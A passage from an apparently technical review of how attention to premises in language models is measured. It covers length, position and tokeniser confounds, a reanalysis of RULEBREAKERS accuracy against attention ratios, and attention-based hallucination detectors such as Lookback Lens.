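Chan and colleagues conclude that differences in how models split the prompts into tokens do not substantially affect their findings. That is reasonable for comparisons between models, including the comparison of these ratios with accuracy. But whether models attend too little to the factual premise depends entirely on whether we measure total attention to the sentence or average attention per token.

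### Token share as a baseline

Two studies from 2026 compare attention with the share of tokens, and both show how much the result depends on where researchers measure it.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) calculated lift for Qwen3-8B as it played fictional characters. They measured attention from the last generated token in the final layer, averaged over heads, to three parts of the text: the character's profile, the dialogue so far and the model's own generated text. Across conversations of 6 to 24 turns, lift was 0.67 to 0.75 for the profile, 1.43 to 3.57 for the dialogue, and 56 to 72 for the model's own text.

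By this standard, the model gives the profile too little attention. But the model's own text has such a high lift that a low lift elsewhere is hard to avoid. If that text were 1% of the tokens and had a lift of 60, it would take 60% of the attention, and everything else would have an average lift of about 0.4.

The lift of the dialogue also fell as conversations grew longer, from 3.57 at 6 turns to 1.78 at 24 turns for well-known characters. Jun and colleagues interpret this as a shift from using the context to relying on the model's own output and memory. But the fall is also compatible with the model giving the dialogue more attention in total. For example, if the dialogue grew from 10% of the tokens to 25%, its share of attention would rise from about 36% to 45% while its lift halved.

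Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, studied models that pick the right instruction file for a task from about 80,000 candidates. Each file has a name, a description and a body. For 75 pairs of tasks and files, they measured attention from the last token of the input, averaged it over heads and rescaled it so that the three parts of the file added up to 1. This keeps any sink outside the file from affecting the figures. They then compared each part's share of attention with its share of the file's tokens:

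$$a_f = \frac{S(f)}{\sum_{g} S(g)}, \qquad b_f = \frac{n_f}{\sum_{g} n_g}$$

Here *f* is one part of the file, and the sums run over all three parts. If length explained attention, *a* would stay close to *b* in every layer, but it didn't. The name made up 3.0% of the tokens but got 26.3% of the attention in layer 19, almost nine times its token share. In the final layer it got 1.5%, half its token share. Looking only at the final layer, as Jun and colleagues mainly did, would suggest that the model neglected the name.

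Zheng and colleagues also report that the body's share of attention in the final layer had almost no correlation with its absolute length (*r* = 0.04). This resembles using length as a covariate, but it is weaker evidence against a length effect than it seems, because the body made up 96.5% of the tokens and got 98.1% of the attention, so its share could vary very little. The same ceiling limits lift to a maximum of *T*/*n*, which is 1.04 for a part with 96.5% of the tokens and 12 for a five-token premise in a 60-token prompt. Lift can therefore exaggerate the contrast between short and long passages.

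### Attention under a generic question

Another baseline is the attention that the same material gets under a generic prompt. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) developed this baseline in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* for models that answer questions about images. They measured attention to each part of an image under the real question, and again under an instruction to write a general description of the image. They divided the first measurement by the second to get relative attention, which should be near 1 for parts of the image that attract attention whatever the question is.

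Adding up these ratios over a region brings back the length problem, because ten patches that each have a ratio of 1 add up to 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the total for the region containing the answer by the average total for regions of the same size elsewhere in the image. For text, the same method would divide the total for "Anne is in Paris" by the average total for other five-token stretches of the prompt. That would control for length without assuming that attention is proportional to it.

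In *Mind's Eye*, a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested whether relative attention is a better guide to errors than raw attention. On 200 of the puzzles, they measured how much attention went to the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The correlation with answering correctly was 0.34 for raw attention and 0.41 for relative attention. Squaring these correlations shows that raw attention accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness and relative attention for about 17%.

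With 200 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.21 to 0.46, so the improvement may be partly chance. Sinha and colleagues adopted relative attention to remove the influence of image tokens that attract attention regardless of the question (the visual counterpart of attention sinks), so the improvement also does not measure the effect of a length correction as such. Still, the result shows that noise in a measure can lower its correlation with accuracy.

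This method would be easy to apply to premises. A researcher could follow the sentences about Anne with the real question in one run and with "Describe the text above" in another, then divide the premise's share of attention in the first run by its share in the second. The premise has the same length, tokens and position from the start of the prompt in both runs, so their effects largely cancel out. If "Anne is in Paris" got a share of 0.08 under the real question and 0.05 under the generic instruction, its relative attention would be 1.6. The weakness is that a model might also attend strongly to "Anne is in Paris" to describe the text, which would make the ratio low even if the model had used the sentence fully in answering the question.

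### Position

Dividing by length does not correct for a premise's position. Jun and colleagues found a lift of 56 to 72 for the model's own text, probably in large part because that text comes immediately before the token from which they measured. In RULEBREAKERS, the factual premise always follows the conditional and is nearer to the question, so a per-token ratio above 1 could reflect its position as much as its content.

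The simplest remedy is to run the Anne question with its premises in both orders and average the two ratios. The order doesn't affect the logic, and averaging would offset the advantage of coming second. Huang and colleagues did this with the responses their models judged, running each pair in both orders and averaging the attention.

Length and position are also easy to confuse when a researcher adds irrelevant text to a prompt. Text placed between the premise and the question makes the prompt longer and moves the premise further from the answer. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) avoided this by adding text only at the beginning, keeping the last 8,000 or so tokens identical at every length. It measured attention from the final 16 tokens. A test of the Anne question could likewise put all the extra text before the premises.

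### Filler tokens

Per-token attention is an average, so unimportant tokens lower it. Suppose the premise "Anne is in Paris" gets 0.08 of the attention, including 0.06 for "Paris". Rewording it as "Anne is at present in the city of Paris" might add five tokens with a weight of 0.002 each. If "Paris" still gets 0.06, the premise's share rises to 0.09, but its per-token attention falls from 0.016 to 0.009. The model then seems to neglect the longer premise, even though it attends to "Paris" as much as before.

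Wu and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They gave a model a text prompt and a network of connected items encoded as tokens, then repeated the network's tokens 5 or 10 times without adding any information. In the last layers, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per network token rose from 0.20 to 0.69 with 5 repetitions and 1.35 with 10. The text therefore went from receiving less attention per token than the network to receiving more.

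For images, the share of total attention and the attention per token can give very different pictures. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image received 54.4% of the attention, but the average text token got 33 times as much as the average image token. Wu and colleagues also removed all but the most informative 10% of image tokens from another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The per-token ratio of text to image attention fell from 15.63 to 3.46, while accuracy barely changed, from 33.23% to 33.70%. Most of the apparent neglect of the image therefore came from including tokens in the average that the model didn't need.

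For short premises, researchers can limit the problem by using the same wording throughout, or by also reporting attention to the words that carry the fact, such as "Paris". The second approach helps only if they choose those words before seeing the attention weights.

### Tokenisers

The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens for a particular model. The implied length ratios for RULEBREAKERS differ by about 6% between models, far too little to explain the differences in the models' attention ratios. Length ratios can differ more when the premises contain rare names, numbers or text in other languages.

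Rare names cause a more serious problem within a single model. A tokeniser usually keeps a common name such as "Paris" whole but splits an unusual one such as "Ngerulmud", the capital of Palau, into several tokens. If "Ngerulmud" takes four tokens, "Anne is in Ngerulmud" has eight tokens and "Anne is in Paris" has five. With the same share of 0.08, per-token attention is 0.010 for the Ngerulmud sentence and 0.016 for the Paris one. Chan and colleagues found that the models' most frequent failures tended to involve less well-known capitals, including Ngerulmud. Per-token attention could therefore be lower on wrong answers simply because obscure names have more tokens, even if the model gave every city's sentence the same share. Counting words instead of tokens would remove this artefact, as would comparing right and wrong answers about the same city.

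## Comparing models: attention and accuracy on premises that contradict each other

If models get the Anne question wrong because they give "Anne is in Paris" too little attention, models that give it more attention should make fewer errors. We can check this directly with results from the RULEBREAKERS study. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao released first results for six open-weight models in *Rulebreakers Challenge* (October 2024). Their final paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, added GPT-4o and gave different attention figures for the original six.

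### The questions and the score

The dataset has 25,600 questions in matched pairs, each with one question like the France version of the Anne question and one like the Germany version. Chan and colleagues call the first kind, where following the rule gives the wrong answer, rulebreakers.

Half of the pairs use modus tollens, as the Anne question does. The rest use disjunctive syllogism, which has the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P". One example is "Anne is in either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden. Anne is not in Sweden." The rule implies that Anne is in Stockholm, which is impossible if she is not in Sweden. If Norway replaces Sweden in both sentences, the conclusion holds.

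Chan and colleagues used templates to produce this many questions. They combined 183 countries and their capitals with six verbs, such as "is in" and "died in", and with five first names. They also used 91 pairs of a type and an example of it, such as brass instrument and trumpet, with two verbs each. About 86% of the questions are about geography. Thousands differ only in a name or a verb, so the set is less varied than one might expect from its size.

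Each question came in ten phrasings, which combined five wordings with two answer formats, yes/no and true/false. The wordings varied in how they put the question, such as asking whether the conclusion follows from the premises or whether the premises entail or support it. Chan and colleagues ran each prompt through the model once and took the most probable next token as the answer, so the models did no written reasoning.

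The main score is paired accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the model rejects the rulebreaker's conclusion and accepts its twin's. A model that always answers yes scores 0. A model that ignores the country in the question and answers yes to both with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. A score above 0.25 therefore requires some sensitivity to the difference between France and Germany.

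### Accuracy and attention in seven models

The score ratios below are the ones corrected for length, and the models are in order of their attention ratio.

| Model | Attention ratio | Input × gradient ratio | Paired accuracy | Accuracy on rulebreakers | Accuracy on twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.829 | 0.814 | 0.609 | 0.736 | 0.865 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.618 | 0.827 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 1.000 |
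| Gemma-2-27B | 1.558 | 0.787 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.397 | 0.740 | 0.476 | 0.563 | 0.910 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.065 | 0.657 | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.896 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.037 | 0.738 | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 0.151 | 0.151 | 1.000 |

In most of the errors, the models accept conclusions that they should reject. Larger models don't reliably avoid this. Llama-3-8B did better than the 70B version, and GPT-4o did worse than Phi-3-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters.

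The two Llama models have the highest attention ratios and the highest accuracy, and the two Phi models are near the bottom on both. Gemma is an exception, with the third-highest attention ratio of the six models but the lowest accuracy by a wide margin. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the relation between attention and failure as less clear-cut than they expected. They suggest that attention is one of several competing factors.

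They don't report a correlation, but anyone can calculate one from their published averages. For all six models, the Pearson correlation between attention ratio and paired accuracy is about 0.53. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, is about 0.66. For input × gradient the Pearson correlation is about 0.36. The Pearson figures depend heavily on which models are included:

| Models included | Attention | Input × gradient |
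|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Without Gemma-2-27B | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Without Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Removing one model can turn a moderate correlation into an almost perfect one, and removing another makes it nearly disappear.

### Why six models cannot settle it

Even if the six models were a random sample of all language models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.53 would run from about −0.50 to 0.94. The results are therefore compatible with a strong positive relation, no relation, or a fairly strong negative one. The rank correlation is no more conclusive. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and 63 of those rankings (almost 9%) would match the attention ranking at least as well as the real accuracy ranking does. A study would need about 26 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.53 at the usual 5% level.

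Those models would also have to be independent, and these six are not. Two come from Meta and two from Microsoft, and models from the same developer tend to share training data, methods and design. The sample is therefore closer to four independent cases than to six.

The shared background allows a cleaner comparison within each family. Llama-3-8B has a higher attention ratio than Llama-3-70B and is more accurate, and the same is true of Phi-3-medium compared with Phi-3-mini. Both comparisons fit the hypothesis, but there is a one in four chance that both would do so by luck, and the two Phi ratios differ by only 0.028. With input × gradient, the more accurate model in each family has the lower ratio.

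The attention figures are not very stable either. In the 2024 version of the paper, Mistral had the highest attention ratio before correction for length, at 0.915, and Gemma the second highest, at 0.852. In the final version, Llama-3-8B had the highest uncorrected ratio and Mistral ranked fourth. Accuracy barely changed between the versions, but the correlation between accuracy and the uncorrected ratios rose from about 0.27 to 0.60.

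Accuracy also depends on the wording of the question, especially for Llama-3-8B, the model at the top of the table. Chan and colleagues found that its paired accuracy varied by more than 0.4 across the ten phrasings, which is more than the gap between its average score and Phi-3-medium's.

### Leaving out Gemma

Nothing in the study suggests that the Gemma measurement went wrong. Gemma's ratio ranks third by both attention and input × gradient, and its accuracy was low in nearly every phrasing. Excluding Gemma as an outlier gives a correlation of 0.97, but the only reason to exclude it is that it doesn't fit the pattern, and dropping results for that reason will strengthen almost any correlation.

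The remaining five models would also be weaker evidence than 0.97 suggests, because they come from only three developers. Phi has the lowest average attention ratio and average accuracy, Mistral is in the middle on both, and Llama is highest on both. Three developers would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

Gemma is arguably the most informative of the six models because it shows that a relatively high attention ratio is not enough for accuracy. This does not contradict Chan and colleagues, who claimed only that sufficient attention is necessary. If they are right, no model should combine a low ratio with high accuracy, and none of the six does. But these results barely test their claim, because only the two Phi models have clearly low ratios, and they belong to the same family.

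### A leaning towards yes

Gemma's accuracy of 0.071 is well below the 0.25 expected from guessing because Gemma answered "yes" to every twin and to about 93% of the rulebreakers. Its few "no" answers were all correct, so the low score doesn't mean that it distinguishes the pairs less well than guessing would.

The probabilities behind the answers support this reading. When Gemma wrongly accepted a rulebreaker, it gave "yes" or "true" an average probability of 98.0%. When it rightly accepted a twin, the average was 99.996%. This left about 2% for all other answers on rulebreakers, compared with 0.004% on twins. All six open models were more confident when accepting twins than when accepting rulebreakers, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign of a latent ability to tell them apart.

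Paired accuracy thus depends on both how well a model separates rulebreakers from their twins and how much evidence it takes for the model to answer no. Attention to "Anne is in Paris" could plausibly affect the separation. There is less reason to expect it to determine a general tendency to answer yes, which training could produce in many ways. If Gemma's low score comes mostly from that tendency, the score is weak evidence of how well it uses the premise.

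The leaning also changes with the task. In another experiment, Chan and colleagues gave the models only the premises and asked them to write the conclusion, or "Nothing follows" if there was none. Mistral answered "Nothing follows" so often that it got nearly all the rulebreakers right and did poorly on the twins. Phi-3-medium also did better on the rulebreakers than on the twins, the reverse of its earlier results. A ranking of models by accuracy in one format is therefore weak evidence of how they handle premises in general.

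### One average per model

The hypothesis is about individual errors, but Chan and colleagues calculated one ratio per model, averaged over rulebreakers and twins, both logical rules, and right and wrong answers. That average can't show whether attention was lower when the model made a mistake.

A pattern across models can even be the opposite of the pattern inside each of them. Take two invented models:

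| | Share of answers correct | Ratio on correct answers | Ratio on wrong answers | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 1.70 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Model B | 20% | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In both models, wrong answers go with more attention than correct ones. Model A has the higher average attention ratio and is also more accurate, so comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that errors go with less attention.

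The attention ratio varied enough within the real models to compare right answers with wrong ones. Phi-3-medium's ratio had a standard deviation of 0.534 across prompts, which was half its average and larger than the difference between its average and Gemma's. In the other five models, the standard deviation was between 0.12 and 0.27. Chan and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones in two other analyses, of how familiar the models were with the cities and of how many of their internal units, or neurons, were active, but not in their analysis of attention.

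The number of activated neurons did not consistently distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In three of the six models, prompts that the model answered wrongly activated more neurons on average than prompts it answered correctly. In Gemma, the counts for right and wrong answers were almost identical in every layer.

### Both routes need the second premise

A high score ratio is also ambiguous, because a model must use "Anne is in Paris" both to apply modus tollens and to detect the contradiction. Likewise, in disjunctive syllogism, "Anne is not in Sweden" both rules out one alternative and contradicts the conclusion. The ratio could therefore be high whether a model detects the contradiction or applies the rule mechanically.

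Gemma accepted every valid conclusion that was geographically true and nearly every valid one that was geographically false, so it seems to apply the rule mechanically. If so, its ratio of 1.558 is not surprising, and more attention to the whole sentence would not obviously help.

A more specific measure might separate the two routes. When the model processes "France" in the conclusion, it could draw on "Paris" in the second premise, which creates the geographical clash, or on "France" in the conditional, which is part of the rule's pattern. Comparing the attention weights on these two words between rulebreakers and their twins would test the hypothesis more directly than comparing the weights on whole sentences, although the information could still travel by other routes.

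### Models differ in more than attention

Even a strong correlation across many models would not show that attention caused the differences in accuracy, because models also differ in training data, size, design and instruction tuning (later training that teaches them to follow requests). Any of these could affect both the attention ratio and accuracy.

Chan and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after further training on a dataset of propositional logic. Its paired accuracy fell from 60.7% to 19.0%. Accuracy on rulebreakers fell from 65.7% to 20.7%, while accuracy on twins rose from 94.7% to 97.2%. The training seems to have made the model apply logical rules more rigidly.

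Chan and colleagues did not measure attention in these two models. Comparing their attention would be more informative than comparing Gemma with Llama, because they have the same architecture and original training. If the ratio fell along with accuracy, that would support the hypothesis. If it stayed the same or rose, training on logic probably changed what the model did with the premise after attending to it.

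The problem of comparing dissimilar models is more severe in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025). Hsiao and Dutta tested 23 models on reasoning tasks but compared attention in only two, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, on a single question. Given "Sterpuses are transparent. Wren is a sterpus", the models had to prove that Wren is transparent. Gemma did so, but GPT-2 copied out both premises correctly and then repeated that Wren is a sterpus instead of drawing the conclusion.

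In the first attention head of the last layer, Gemma's attention score was high for "transparent", while GPT-2's scores were high for words such as "Every" and "is". Hsiao and Dutta suggest that how a model distributes its attention may play a crucial role in reasoning. But Gemma-2-9B has 79 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 they used, which was the smallest version, and was trained on different data. The numbering of heads is also arbitrary, so the first head of one model need not correspond to the first head of another.

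They also looked at other heads. Leaving aside the first token, 13 of Gemma's 16 heads in that comparison gave most attention to "transparent", the word it was about to write. Four of GPT-2's heads gave most attention to "ster", the start of the wrong word it was about to write. In both models, these heads attended to the next word whether or not it was right. Copying heads would produce this pattern, which doesn't show whether GPT-2 failed because of where it attended or attended there because it was already going to repeat the premise.

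### Familiarity with the places

Chan and colleagues also tested a rival factor, a model's confidence about the places in the question. They took the same sentence completions that had screened out unknown cities and recorded the probability of the first token of the right country's name. They then compared this probability between the pairs the model got right and those it got wrong.

| Model | Familiarity, correct pairs | Familiarity, incorrect pairs |
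|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.906 | 0.872 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.977 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.914 |

Familiarity was higher on correct pairs in five of the seven models, as predicted, and lower in Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. The differences are small, and the largest is 0.034, in Phi-3-mini, where familiarity varied between cities by four or five times that much. Chan and colleagues report statistically significant differences (*p* < 0.001), but each city appears in 600 pairs, so a test that counts those pairs as separate observations will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

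The results for individual cities follow a similar pattern. Besides Ngerulmud, the capitals on which the models most often failed include Funafuti in Tuvalu, Gitega in Burundi and Maseru in Lesotho. They most often succeeded on New Delhi, Madrid and Tokyo, and also did well on Mexico City and Kuwait City. Chan and colleagues suspect that it helps when a capital shares its country's name, because a model can then detect the contradiction between "Anne is in Mexico City" and "Anne is not in Mexico" just by comparing words.

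Familiarity and accuracy have the opposite relation across models from the one they have across questions within most models. Familiarity with the cities was highest in Gemma, which had the lowest paired accuracy, and lowest in Llama-3-8B, which had the highest paired accuracy. Comparisons between models and within them could also give different results for attention.

Familiarity and attention could be parts of the same explanation, since Chan and colleagues suppose that unfamiliar names lead a model to overlook the premise. But they averaged the attention ratio over all prompts, so we can't tell from their figures whether the ratio falls for cities such as Funafuti. The familiarity test also covers only the cities in the dataset, not the trumpets or geese.

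### Marking the second premise as a fact

Another way to test the hypothesis is to emphasize the second premise. Chan and colleagues first asked whether the conclusion was correct given the context and common sense. They then repeated the question with "Suppose we are told that" before the first premise and "However, as a matter of fact" before the second.

| Model | Paired accuracy without the marking | With the marking | Change in points |
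|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 8.65% | 31.27% | +22.62 |
| Phi-3-medium | 29.14% | 44.66% | +15.52 |
| GPT-4o | 19.78% | 31.92% | +12.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.56% | 28.72% | +4.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.94% | 69.12% | +3.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.53% | 40.09% | +0.56 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.39% | 56.19% | −3.20 |

Gemma improved substantially. Its accuracy on twins stayed at almost 100%, so the improvement did not come from answering "no" more often in general. Mistral's overall accuracy barely changed, because its accuracy on rulebreakers rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on twins fell by 11.6 points. This suggests that Mistral mainly became more likely to answer "no".

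Gemma, with the third highest attention ratio, gained the most from the marking, while Phi-3-mini, with the lowest, gained only about 4 points. If the marking works by correcting a lack of attention, Phi-3-mini should have gained the most. The comparison is not decisive, because Chan and colleagues did not report how the marking changed the models' attention, and the original ratios come from differently worded prompts.

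The added words also change the meaning. "Suppose we are told" suggests that the conditional might be false, and "as a matter of fact" indicates which sentence to trust, so a person might well answer differently too. For the modus tollens questions, the new wording makes the conditional unnecessary, because anyone who accepts that Anne is in Paris can say from geography alone that she is in France and not in Germany. The marking may therefore have helped by letting models answer from knowledge of geography instead of reasoning from the conditional.

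Reminding the models to take their factual knowledge into account helped much less. When Chan and colleagues added this reminder to the original questions, no model gained more than 3.4 points. Llama-3-8B rejected more rulebreakers but also many more twins, so it lost 8 points. Telling a model to use its knowledge evidently doesn't ensure that it uses the right premise.

### Newer models

All six attention ratios come from models released in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on later ones. Related work on newer models has measured only their answers, not their attention. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion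 than when the two conflicted, as when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and as much as 46.9 points in weaker ones.

That test rewards a model for following the form of an argument regardless of what the argument says about the world, whereas RULEBREAKERS penalises it for doing so. A model that improves on the syllogisms by ignoring meaning could do worse on the Anne question, while one that works out which standard the questioner intends could do well on both. The syllogism results don't show which of these a model is doing, and they include no attention measurements.

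The existing questions are enough to make the missing comparison. Chan and colleagues have published the dataset with matching labels for the two members of each pair, so anyone with an open-weight model can record its attention on each rulebreaker and check whether attention was lower when the model answered incorrectly.

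## Comparing right and wrong answers from the same model

When researchers compare a model's wrong answers with its own right ones, the training, design and tokeniser are the same for every answer, so they cannot explain a difference in attention. Researchers can also compare thousands of questions instead of six models. With 2,417 questions, the number in one study below, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from 0.06 to 0.14, so they can detect even a weak relation.

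Even with the same model, the questions it gets right may differ from those it gets wrong. An obscure name or an awkward position in the prompt can lower both attention and accuracy without one causing the other. The best way to control for this is to ask the same question many times, with small changes that don't affect the correct answer, and compare the right and wrong responses. Few studies do this, and they disagree: wrong answers come with less attention to the relevant text in some tasks and more in others.

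### Finding an answer among twenty documents

Some questions need facts from more than one document. To say where a film's director was born, a model might need one document naming the director and another giving the birthplace. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) studied such questions with the MuSiQue dataset, where each question requires two to four documents and the prompt contains up to 20, most of them irrelevant.

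They gave each document *d* a contribution score in each layer *l*:

$$C_l(d) = \frac{1}{HM} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i^{\,l,h}(d)$$

Here *H* is the number of heads in the layer, *M* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *S* is the document's attention share in one head, measured from one answer token. The score is therefore an average share, not corrected for the document's length. The peak is the highest score of any document, needed or not.

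Huang and colleagues put each question's documents in 20 random orders and had Qwen2.5 7B answer without written reasoning. The median peak attention was 2.22 on correct answers and 1.72 on wrong ones. A share of attention in one layer can't exceed 1, so these figures must be sums over layers, although the paper does not state this. If they cover all 28 of the model's layers, the average share per layer is about 0.079 on correct answers and 0.061 on wrong ones.

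On correct answers, the document containing the answer consistently got the most attention. On wrong answers, its lead was smaller, and the most-attended irrelevant document got almost as much attention as the needed ones. Sinha and colleagues found something similar with visual puzzles. When models chose the right option, they attended to it much more than to the others, but when they chose a wrong one, their attention to it was statistically indistinguishable from their attention to the right one. In both studies, models that went wrong seem to have divided their attention between the right candidate and wrong ones.

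Huang and colleagues also compared the 20 orders of each question's documents. When they kept only the answer from the order with the highest peak, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. They repeated the test with ten orders per question on two parts of another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, where accuracy rose from 42.1% to 49.3% and from 15.0% to 19.4%. Each question has the same documents in every order, so neither its difficulty nor the documents' length can explain these gains.

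Position might explain these results, though. In the orders with the highest attention peaks, the document containing the answer was usually near the end of the prompt, close to the question. The same model was more accurate when the needed documents came last. A late position could therefore raise attention and accuracy separately. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare prompts in which the document containing the answer has the same position.

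Measuring attention from the answer tokens is also a problem because the model has already chosen those tokens. A correct answer usually appears word for word in one of the documents, so its tokens can attend to the matching words. A wrong answer may match no document or several. A high attention peak could therefore be partly a result of the correct answer rather than a reason for it.

Even in this study, more attention doesn't always go with better answers. When five irrelevant documents separated each pair of needed ones, the first document in the chain got more attention than any other needed document except the last. When the needed documents were adjacent, the first got less attention than any of the others. Yet without extra training, the model was less accurate when the needed documents were far apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that a document's hidden states absorb information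 from a needed document just before it, so the model needs to attend less to the earlier one.

They also deleted the first document in the chain. Attention to the last document barely changed, but accuracy could fall sharply. On two-document questions whose first fact the model had not learned in training, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 7B model they had trained on MuSiQue fell from 63.9% to 36.2%. Strong attention to the document with the answer evidently does not show that the model has all the information it needs.

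### Detectors built from attention

The recall study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues was an early attempt to turn such differences into an error detector. Their SAT Probe takes the attention from the last prompt token to a key phrase, such as a basketball player's name, in every head, and combines the figures by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_h w_h A_h + b\Big)$$

*A* is the attention in head *h*, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers fit the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* to answers they have already marked right or wrong.

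Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets. Combining the probe with the model's confidence mostly predicted errors better than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. In the two smaller Llama-2 models, attention from roughly the first half of the layers predicted errors with no loss in average performance. The researchers remark that one might equally have expected the opposite result, with more attention on wrong answers. Attention did not explain every error, since the model sometimes attended to the phrase and still failed. Because the probe concerns recalled facts, it is mainly of historical interest for questions about supplied text.

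Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, applied the idea to supplied text. Their lookback ratio compares a head's attention to the prompt with its attention to what the model has written so far. If the prompt has *N* tokens and the model has written *t* − 1 tokens, the ratio is

$$LR = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}, \qquad A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} \alpha_j$$

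Both parts of the ratio are averages per token. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to a 1,000-token article and 0.40 to the 50 tokens of the summary so far. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, so the ratio is only about 0.07. The formula also counts the opening marker as context, so a head that attends mainly to this attention sink will appear to look back at the article. The ratio measures attention to the whole article rather than to the sentence that mattered.

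Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions about supplied passages, and GPT-4o marked the parts that the text did not support. They then trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads, averaged over each stretch of output. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random supported stretch above a random unsupported one. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 85.3% when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 82.0% when trained on summaries and tested on questions. A similar classifier that used hidden states from one layer scored 83.6% and 84.7% on the same two tests.

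In those tests, GPT-4o had already separated the supported stretches of text from the unsupported ones. When the detector had to judge fixed windows of eight tokens instead, which is more realistic, its scores on the new task fell to about 66%.

The classifier can also improve the output by picking whichever of the model's eight candidates for the next few words looks best supported. On another set of news articles, this raised the proportion of faithful summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method selects among outputs without changing the model's attention, as does keeping the document order with the highest peak, so the gain can't show that attention caused the errors. A classifier that read only the text, trained on far more data, did just as well when used to pick candidates (59.0%).

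### How the detectors fared later

Many detectors have followed *Lookback Lens*. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes several that analyse the shape of the attention pattern instead of its total. One of them, LapEigvals, treats the pattern as a network of connected tokens and scored 88.9% on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Other detectors use more than attention weights. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents, *TPA* (2025) reports an AUROC of 82.4% for a detector that traces the sources of each token's probability inside the model. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports more than 80% for one that uses features extracted from hidden states.

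In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), every detector tested did worse on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones. Their F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.09 to 0.23 lower. Between 14% and 22% of the responses had contexts too long to process, which the paper calls a structural limitation of attention-based detection.

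The hardest test for a detector is a model it has never seen. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. Lookback Lens averaged 51.5% on RAGTruth, which is close to guessing, and 57.1% when similar heads were matched across models. Using only the probabilities of the output tokens gave 59.8%. The paper's own detector, designed to ignore how a model numbers its heads, reached 69.4%, or 65.6% without the token probabilities. These results measure transfer between models, so they don't contradict the much better scores of Lookback Lens on the model it was trained on.

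Chuang and colleagues transferred their classifier from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B with scores of 73.5% and 78.2%, but only after fitting a mapping between the two models' heads. Bar-Shalom and colleagues show why a mapping is necessary. They compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same unsupported token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the ratios of heads in the same position correlated at only 0.04.

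The classifier's failure on a new model without any matching fits poorly with the simple version of the hypothesis. If neglect of the context showed up as a low ratio in most heads, the classifier should work fairly well on the new model, because a low ratio would mean the same thing in nearly every head. The failure suggests that which heads attend to the context is more informative than how much the model attends to it overall.

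### Why a good classifier does not imply low attention

The coefficients of Lookback Lens support this interpretation. In some heads, a higher lookback ratio made the classifier more likely to label the output as supported, and in others less likely. On summaries, the classifier scored 75.4% using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, 74.4% using the 100 with the most negative, and 82.8% using the 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads keep the output tied to the source, while the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written.

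A classifier can exploit such a mixture even when the total never changes. Take an invented model with two heads:

| | Attention to the premise, head A | Attention to the premise, head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
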